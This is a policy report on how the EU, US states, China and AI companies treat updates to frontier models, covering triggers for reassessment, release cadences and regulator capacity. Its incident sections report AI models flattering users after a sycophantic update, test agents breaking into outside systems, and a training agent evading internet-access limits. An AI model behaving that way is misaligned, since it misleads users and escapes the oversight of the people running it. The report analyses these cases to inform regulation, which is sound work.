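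The March update doesn't require a second notice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training, as part of the same model. A developer could therefore sell the post-trained version as a new product without a new Article 52 notice. A new pre-training run creates a new model, even if the name stays the same.

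Updates instead fall under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined when the Code came out, so it had to show compliance another way. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to a model report, the baseline document that explains why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The developer must give the Commission's AI Office access to the report by the time it releases the model. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

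The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model answers, new kinds of use, and serious incidents. For a deliberate change, the developer must finish the reassessment and the updated report before releasing the new version. It has five business days from confirming the report to give the AI Office access to it. If the developer confirmed the report and released the update on Monday 1 March, the AI Office might not see the report until 8 March.

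Whether the imaginary update needs a new report therefore depends on the reasoning in the old one. If the December report justified the risk of cyberattacks as acceptable because the model was poor at finding security holes, the update undermines that justification. If the report relied on filters that block hacking requests, the developer could argue that the filters still work and the justification holds, though a more capable model behind the same filters surely poses a different risk.

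HSE's test for offshore installations is stricter on this point, because a change is material if the analysis has to be redone. Under the Code, a developer can look at the update, conclude that its justification still holds, and send nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must carry out the full risk process before releasing a new model or "ahead of a significant update of an existing one". This is a fair summary, but it leaves the developer to judge which updates are significant.

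As a backstop, the developer must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It needn't do so if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". So if the developer wrongly classes an update as minor, the AI Office should normally receive a report covering it within six months.

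The "similarly safe or safer" category resembles the FDA's clearance of devices that are equivalent to one already on the market. The developer compares the model with a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different kind of risk, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known difference that could reasonably be expected to increase risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify, but the imaginary update probably wouldn't because of its better hacking scores.

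The developer of a model that qualifies may do without independent external evaluators and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, need not publish a summary of the report. The main weakness is that the comparison relies on benchmarks chosen before anyone knew what the new version could do. Like the retrained hospital alarm in FDA's guidance, a new version could gain an ability that no existing benchmark measures. The condition on known differences helps only if the developer has noticed the ability.

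Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

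### When a customer modifies the model

Customers also post-train models, especially when the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer counts as the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

For the imaginary model, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A bank that fine-tuned the model with 10²² operations would use about one seven-thousandth of the threshold, so it would have none of the duties of a model's provider. A customer that doesn't know how much computing the original model took uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. When the Commission issued the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

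A company can calculate the rule's result in advance and an inspector can check it, but the rule is a poor measure of danger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). A rule based on computing power would class that modification as trivial. A test based on tonnage has the same weakness, as the Irish example of two toxic liquids in one tank showed.

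### California lets the developer write the screening test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one it has already released. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

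The developer puts the report on its website and doesn't have to send it to anyone or wait for a response, so it could release the update at the same moment it publishes the report.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Most regulators in the other industries wrote or approved the screening test, whereas under SB 53 each company writes its own. One developer might require a new report whenever a model enters a higher risk category, while another requires one whenever scores on hacking tests rise noticeably. The March update could then need a report at the second company but not at the first.

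The developer must follow its framework, including any criterion published in it, and can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. But it can change the criterion, and it has 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework with a justification. A developer could therefore loosen its criterion on 1 March, release the update the same day without a report, and explain the new criterion on 31 March. Thompson's objection to nuclear operators who narrowed the NRC's rule by editing their own safety reports would also apply here. The public justification is some deterrent, since journalists and competitors would notice a criterion that changed just before a release.

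Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic reports on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to write a framework. The statute gives them no criteria for deciding when a modification is substantial.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) handles accumulated changes well in one respect, because it counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later updated with another 2 × 10²⁵ reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and becomes a frontier model, even though neither stage would pass the threshold alone. Once a model has passed it, however, the law sets no limit on how far a series of minor updates can take the model from the version the developer last reported on.

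The definition of "deploy" also leaves out some changes. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but not mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The developer's own staff could therefore start using the March version in January without the model being deployed. A large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

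California can recover at most $1 million per violation from a large developer. National Law Review notes that the state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, so the state could eventually tighten the rule.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its trigger and timing for reports, and its 30-day deadline for publishing framework changes, match California's almost word for word because the governor negotiated amendments after first signing the act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The main difference for model updates is that New York has set up an office to oversee the law.

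Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement filed with that office. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement doesn't work like a licence. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. Releasing the March update wouldn't require a new statement.

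The office, known as DIGIT, can make rules, including additional reporting requirements, so it might eventually set a common threshold for a substantial modification. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. A reviewer comparing several frameworks could at least see which company has the loosest criterion. The Act doesn't give the office power to approve or reject a framework before a release.

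New York also controls the timetable for reporting on internal use more closely. A developer must submit summaries quarterly unless DIGIT accepts another schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If the developer's staff began using the March version on 10 January, the state would receive a summary of any risk assessment by 30 April, 110 days later.

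A large developer that fails to publish a required report, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's attorney general set up a unit to lead enforcement in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A smaller developer that skips a report on an updated model also breaks the law, but only large developers are liable for this penalty.

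Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same trigger as the other two states' laws and requires machine-readable summaries. Large developers don't have to publish a framework under it until 1 January 2028, so for a year Illinois will require reports on substantially modified models without requiring the framework that defines which models those are. Large developers will already have frameworks for California and New York, though.

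Illinois usefully adds an annual independent audit, also from January 2028. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including the duty to report on modified models. It sees the unredacted documents, and it can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

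An auditor could therefore ask for a list of the year's updates, check which ones the developer classed as insubstantial, and compare the reasons with the framework. NRC inspectors check evaluations under section 50.59 in a similar way, except that here the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also mostly has to accept the developer's criterion, because the audit assesses compliance. If the developer misclassified the March 2027 update, that update would have been in public use for at least ten months before the first audits began.

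The federal government has no equivalent law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These commitments concern how a company governs itself, so a model update would be reviewed only if the controls or the auditor flagged it.

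### China: strict before opening, lighter afterwards

In China, a company must wait before opening a new public service but has time to report later changes. Under rules from 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and complete a filing. The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains that the provincial internet regulator passes a model's filing to the national regulator, which publishes the filing number. Although officials call this a filing, the service cannot open without it, so it works much like prior acceptance.

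By 1 November 2025, 611 services had completed the process, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). Another 306 apps had registered with a local office, a lighter route open to services that directly call a model someone else has filed. The law firm Han Kun (2023) advised that a trial version with enough users may already count as a public service, so a company can't easily avoid the procedure by labelling a launch as a test.

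Separate rules on recommendation algorithms cover later changes, and give the provider ten working days after a change to update its filing. The filing includes the service's name and form, its field of use, the type of algorithm and the provider's own safety assessment. If the imaginary developer offered its model in China with a completed filing, and the update altered any of these details, it would have until 15 March to report the new details. If the developer decided that a post-trained version of the same model left them all accurate, it would have nothing to report.

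*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, says that providers should repeat their security assessment after an important update. The provider decides which updates are important and carries out the assessment itself. The rules don't state when an updated model becomes a new one that needs its own filing, so a cautious company would ask the regulator before releasing a major version.

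China has stricter rules for updating cars than for updating chatbots. Carmakers must file every update beforehand, while a chatbot company can retrain its model first and correct its filing two weeks later. The internet regulator controls chatbots mainly through its power to decide who may open a service and to act against services that produce forbidden content.

### One update under each law

The table shows the most each set of rules would require for the March update, assuming whoever classifies it decides that it counts.

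| Rules | Who classifies the update | What follows | When | Does the release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Code of Practice | The developer | Full reassessment and an updated report to the AI Office | Finished by 1 March, access by 8 March | Only for the developer's own work |
| EU, recruitment tool that adopts the update | The tool's provider | New conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself | Before the switch, from 2 December 2027 | Only for the provider's own work |
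| California | The developer, under its own framework | Public report | 1 March | Only until the report is out |
| New York | The developer; the state can review its framework | Public report | 1 March | Only until the report is out |
| Illinois | The developer; an auditor checks from 2028 | Public report with machine-readable summaries | 1 March | Only until the report is out |
| White House accord | The company | No known duty specific to an update | No deadline | No |
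| China | The developer | Revised filing | 15 March | No, unless the regulator treats it as a new service |

If the developer decides that the update doesn't count, it sends and publishes nothing on 1 March under any of these laws. The EU's six-monthly report would probably be the first document to mention the update.

Regulators and courts have had little time to settle what counts as a modification. By December 2026 the Commission's power to fine model developers was only four months old, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. In an early dispute in California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a new version of its coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only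 if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer accused of misclassifying an update could make the same defence, since it would also have written the definition of "substantially modified".

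## How often AI developers change their models and what they check first

Between August 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI released new language models 17 times through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. Some releases included several models, and one included GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the Californian dispute. OpenAI also altered several models in that time without renaming them, and these changes are harder to count.

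### Forty-two releases in fifteen months

The three largest American developers publish dated notes on their products. The table below combines OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google's Gemini API changelog (2026). It covers language models that any paying customer could use, including previews, and counts models that one company launched on the same day as one release. It leaves out models for images, speech, video and robots, models whose weights the developer published, and models reserved for approved users, such as OpenAI's cyber and biology models. The day of the month is in brackets.

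| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (7) | Opus 4.1 (5) | |
| September | GPT-5-Codex (23) | Sonnet 4.5 (29) | 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, new previews (25) |
| October | GPT-5 pro (6) | Haiku 4.5 (15) | |
| November | GPT-5.1 (13) | Opus 4.5 (24) | 3 Pro (18) |
| December | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4), GPT-5.2 (11) | | 3 Flash (17) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) | | |
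| February | GPT-5.3-Codex (24) | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | 3.1 Pro (19) |
| March | GPT-5.3 Instant (3), GPT-5.4 (5), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17) | | 3.1 Flash-Lite (3) |
| April | GPT-5.5 (24) | Opus 4.7 (16) | |
| May | | Opus 4.8 (28) | 3.5 Flash (19) |
| June | | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | |
| July | GPT-5.6 (9) | Opus 5 (24) | 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21) |
| August | | | 3.7 Flash (13) |
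| September | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | 3.8 Flash (2) |
| October | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) | Haiku 5.5 (7) | 4 Argon (13) |

| | Releases | Median interval | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 24 days | 2 days | 76 days |
| Anthropic | 15 | 22.5 days | 6 days | 73 days |
| Google | 10 | 41 days | 12 days | 77 days |

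The OpenAI dates are when each model reached the API, but some coding models were available earlier in OpenAI's own products. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, launched on 5 February, 19 days before the date in the table. Google has few releases, so its median is sensitive to which ones are counted. Without the September 2025 previews, which kept the old version number, the median would be 35 days.

Anthropic has been changing its models more often. The median of its first seven intervals between changes, up to the end of May 2026, was 42 days, and the median of the last seven was 21 days. OpenAI's pace shows no clear trend.

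These medians overstate how often any one product changes, because each company sells models in several sizes. A customer who always used the newest Claude Opus would have changed model six times, at a median interval of 65 days. That is still shorter than the 90 days HSE allows itself for one material change to an oil platform. Google's Flash line changed fastest, with versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 all released within 43 days.

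Developers can release a model while still calling it a preview. Google offered Gemini 3 Pro to customers as a preview for 111 days, then replaced it with the 3.1 preview without ever declaring it generally available. A change rule that applied only from general availability would not have covered Gemini 3 Pro.

### New base models, further training and unchanged names

Under the Commission's guidelines, a new pre-training run creates a new model and post-training doesn't. Outsiders can rarely tell which of the two produced a release. None of the three sets of notes identifies a model in the table as the product of a new pre-training run, but a few entries describe versions of existing models. OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding, and Anthropic called Opus 4.1 an incremental update to Opus 4. GPT-5 pro is a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing when it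 answers.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. A company could retrain a model from scratch and raise its number by 0.1, or post-train an old model and give it a new name. A regulator that needed to know what had changed would have to ask for the training records.

Developers sometimes change a model without giving it a new name. The examples below come from the changelogs and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's notes.

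| Date | Name the user saw | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better at recognising users in distress |
| 10 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Less time spent reasoning before it answers |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, clearer advice |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Shorter, more natural answers |
| 25 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Corrected a fault that had degraded their understanding of images |
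| 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google sends requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 in ChatGPT, for users who don't pay or are on the cheaper Go plan | Shorter and less flattering answers |

Some of these updates changed safety-relevant behaviour. The October 2025 update changed how the model responds to people in crisis, and OpenAI also began sending the updated model some sensitive conversations that had previously gone to a reasoning model. The company consulted mental health experts, and the change may well have been an improvement, but a regulator watching for new model names would have missed it.

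In its January change, OpenAI meant to shorten the reasoning time on two settings but accidentally shortened it on a third, called Extended, as well. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Nobody had decided to change Extended, so OpenAI would not have applied a screening test to that change. A safety evaluation run on Extended in December would not have described the product in January.

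After correcting the image fault in September, OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. The faulty versions had been available for only three days, but a hospital that had tested GPT-6 Sol on scans during that time would have had to repeat the tests.

Google's redirection affects customers more directly. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor 56 days after the model became available. If a company had built a recruitment tool on 3.7 Flash and assessed it under the EU's future high-risk rules, Google would have changed the tool's main component while the company's own code stayed the same. Google announces such changes, but the company would have to notice the announcement and decide whether it had made a substantial modification.

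Some customers choose a model name whose underlying model changes. For example, OpenAI's API offers "chat-latest", which always points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and had changed the underlying model four times by 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for commercial products, which is sensible because a fixed baseline document can't describe a model that keeps changing.

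The last row also shows that one name can cover different models at the same time. The October update applied to free users and to the fallback model for paying users who reach their message limits, but it did not change paying users' main GPT-6 model. A safety report on "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" would therefore have to specify which model it covers.

Finally, developers change the software around a model. In October 2026 OpenAI let customers' agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) schedule their own follow-up work. It also let customers delegate to another model some decisions about whether an agent may use a tool. These features could affect risk more than a change of tone does, and the EU's Code of Practice lists access to new tools as a possible reason to update a model report.

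### What makes a company test again

Early company policies tied new tests to computing power. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied from October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment of a model if its "effective compute" was at least four times that of the last model assessed this way, or if six months' worth of improvements from post-training and similar methods had built up. Effective compute is the number of training operations, adjusted for better methods. If a company uses twice the computing and its new methods get 1.5 times as much out of each operation, effective compute triples.

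That model, with its tripled compute, would have been below Anthropic's trigger but above OpenAI's. The first version of OpenAI's policy, in December 2023, called for testing for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

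*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that a fourfold trigger was too wide. It cited research in which language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so something dangerous could conceivably appear within a threefold increase or less. The worry was reasonable but speculative, since that ability isn't itself dangerous. The larger weakness of both triggers is that compute is a poor measure of changes made in post-training. The imaginary update of March 2027 was better at finding security holes but would have raised raw compute by a factor of only 1.05. Anthropic's six-month condition was meant to catch such updates, though it could take months to do so.

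All three companies have since moved to triggers that depend mainly on a judgement about the model's abilities.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Would the March 2027 update count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | The calendar, with a risk report every three to six months, and a published discussion if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those in the last report | Yes, if Anthropic judged the gain significant; otherwise the next risk report would cover it |
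| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address, including small updates with unexpectedly large gains | Only if the gain brought it near a threshold that the safeguards don't cover |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | The first outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance | Probably, because it writes better software |

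Anthropic's change goes furthest. Its rule used to tie the assessment to a model but now mostly ties it to a date, as HSE's five-year review does, so one risk report can cover several releases. Anthropic made seven of the releases in the table between 5 February and 24 July 2026. A single six-monthly report might have had to cover all of them, except those that needed their own discussion because they were significantly more capable.

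This suits a company whose releases overlap, and it counts small changes together. But a trigger such as "significantly more capable" leaves more to the company's judgment than a fourfold increase in effective compute did. Calculating effective compute also requires estimates, but an outside auditor could at least check the arithmetic.

OpenAI's policy only works if the company runs at least a quick set of tests on every update, because it can't know without testing whether a small update has produced an unexpectedly large gain. The framework provides for automated tests that OpenAI can run often, and keeps slower expert studies for models that may be near a threshold. This is a sensible use of testing time if the quick tests measure the right abilities.

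The framework also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. A trigger based on compute would have missed both. Covering them is an important improvement because fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

Each company's own staff decide whether the trigger applies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, while Google DeepMind's internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. These internal bodies can overrule a product team.

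The policies may also change again soon. In May 2026, OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks, and announced a separate document on its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*). Axios reported that by August, after a serious incident, OpenAI was planning to rewrite its safety rules.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

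On 25 April 2025 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. According to the release note, the update improved when the model saved memories and how well it solved science and mathematics problems. Four days later OpenAI announced that it had withdrawn the update because the model had become too agreeable, or sycophantic.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), explained what had gone wrong. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the one that had limited flattery.

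The update had been through the company's normal checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding | Good |
| Safety tests, mainly for harmful answers to dangerous requests | Passed |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in this process, and it relied on good figures despite a few testers' unease.

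OpenAI began sending out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

This update would not have counted as significant under any of the policies in the last table. It used little extra compute, and the policies track dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or hacking, not flattery. Advance notice to a regulator would probably not have helped either. If OpenAI had sent a regulator its release note, which discussed memory and mathematics, the regulator would have had no reason to object. A regulator that demanded the full test results would have seen good scores, and might not have learned of the testers' doubts without asking for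 them.

OpenAI then changed its procedure. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give more weight to manual testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In management-of-change terms, the company added to the effects it checks for and gave its testers more authority to stop a change.

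The remedy had limits, and in October 2026 OpenAI was still adjusting a ChatGPT model to make it less flattering. Measuring flattery doesn't remove it, and OpenAI still benefits commercially from users' approval.

A smaller case ended better because OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the fault. In June 2025 the company updated o4-mini, a reasoning model, to improve the length of its answers. It withdrew the new version less than a week later, after the monitoring detected a rise in content flags, which mark material that may break OpenAI's rules. The fault had no obvious connection to answer length, so probably only a check of the whole model would have found it.

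Both cases depended on returning quickly to the previous version. Developers that run their models on their own computers can do this for every user at once, and can also withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, and began restoring it on 1 July. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither, because customers keep their copies.

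### Incidents before release

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing or training models. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

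Both companies then interrupted some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and, for several weeks, paused the training tasks it considered riskier.

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said publicly that it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

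Little of this appears in the release table. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, days after announcing the wider pause, and GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later. According to Reuters, it shelved the October release of a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. A rule that applied only at release would have covered the two released models but none of the events that led to the pauses.

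On 28 September OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set separate thresholds for deployment and further training. The blogger thezvi welcomed this at the time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Company policies usually include testing during training, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

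The laws and the documents companies write to comply with them have focused on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight. The September incident fits that description fairly well, but the model was in training, and the framework's wording refers to deployment.

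Before a training run, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so a safety case for the run, unlike one for a release, couldn't rest on test results. It would have to argue mainly that limits on network access, monitoring by people or other models, and a reliable way to stop the run would prevent the model from causing serious harm, whatever it learned. A reviewer can inspect these arrangements in advance, much as HSE's specialists examine a platform's fire protection.

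It would also need its own test for material changes. The model changes continuously during a run, so treating every new version as a material change would be unworkable. The arrangements around the model change less often, so natural triggers would be a new tool, a connection to the internet or a new kind of task. A score on a hacking test above the level assumed in the safety case would be another. Section 50.59 is a precedent because it requires American nuclear operators to apply its criteria to tests and experiments as well as to permanent modifications.

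The main objection to requiring developers to stop a training run for review is cost. A frontier run occupies a great deal of expensive equipment, so stopping one halfway costs a developer more than delaying a finished product by a week. A stop could also give an advantage to competitors not bound by the rule. However, OpenAI stopped its own runs in August and September without any such rule, after the incidents had happened. Settling the safety case before a run starts would move much of the delay to the planning stage, when the equipment can still do other work.

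## Whether regulators could review model changes before release

Prior acceptance works only if the regulator has staff who can judge the model. China's internet regulator already decides whether a new chatbot may launch. The EU, the UK and the US each have a public body that specialises in advanced models. These bodies differ greatly in size, and none approves models before release.

### Who could do the reviewing

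The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission was expanding the office as the powers took effect, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports. The think tank Pour Demain had judged the planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

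The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT. If that count goes back to the institute's founding in November 2023, the institute has tested roughly one model a month. It gets access by agreement with the developers.

The American body recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The government fired one director within days of their appointment in April 2026, and the successor resigned a few months later. The center has also stopped publishing its research. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by Gates and Szakal of the center's parent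 institute, shows a request to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year.

CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office. Some people think the arrangement could bring the center more influence and money, while others fear that officials could tone down findings to please the industry. That concern would be more serious under prior acceptance, because the same staff would decide whether a company could sell its product.

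### How long outsiders have had with a model

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that by April 2025 OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

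The US government can now get a longer window for review. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed the signing over fears that the order would harm American competitiveness.

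Thirty days is about half the time testers took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. They have better tools than they did in 2023, but the models are also far more capable, so it's hard to say whether a month is now enough.

### The workload of prior acceptance

The average number of cases under review equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the length of a review in years. The starting figures in the example below are invented.

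If five developers each make eight material releases a year, the regulator receives 40 submissions. With a three-month review, it has 40 × 0.25 = 10 open on average. If each review takes 60 assessor-days, the year's work is 2,400 days. One person works about 220 days a year, so the regulator needs about eleven full-time assessors.

| Change to the example | Submissions a year | Open at once | Assessors needed |
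|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Ten developers | 80 | 20 | 22 |
| 11.2 releases per developer, the average for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025–26 | 56 | 14 | 15 |
| 30 submissions per developer, because updates under an unchanged name also count | 150 | 38 | 41 |
| One-month review | 40 | 3 | 11 |
| 180 assessor-days per review | 40 | 10 | 33 |
| Ten developers, 11.2 releases each, 180 assessor-days | 112 | 28 | 92 |

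A shorter deadline does not change the amount of work. If the deadline is one month instead of three, the regulator has fewer cases open at once but needs about three people on each instead of one.

The effort per review is the most uncertain figure. If the UK institute's staff spent a tenth of their time on testing and tested twelve models a year, each model took about 180 assessor-days. The tenth is a guess, and a regulator checking a developer's own evidence might need less time than a team running its own tests. Even so, 60 days is probably low for a new flagship model, though it may be high for a small update.

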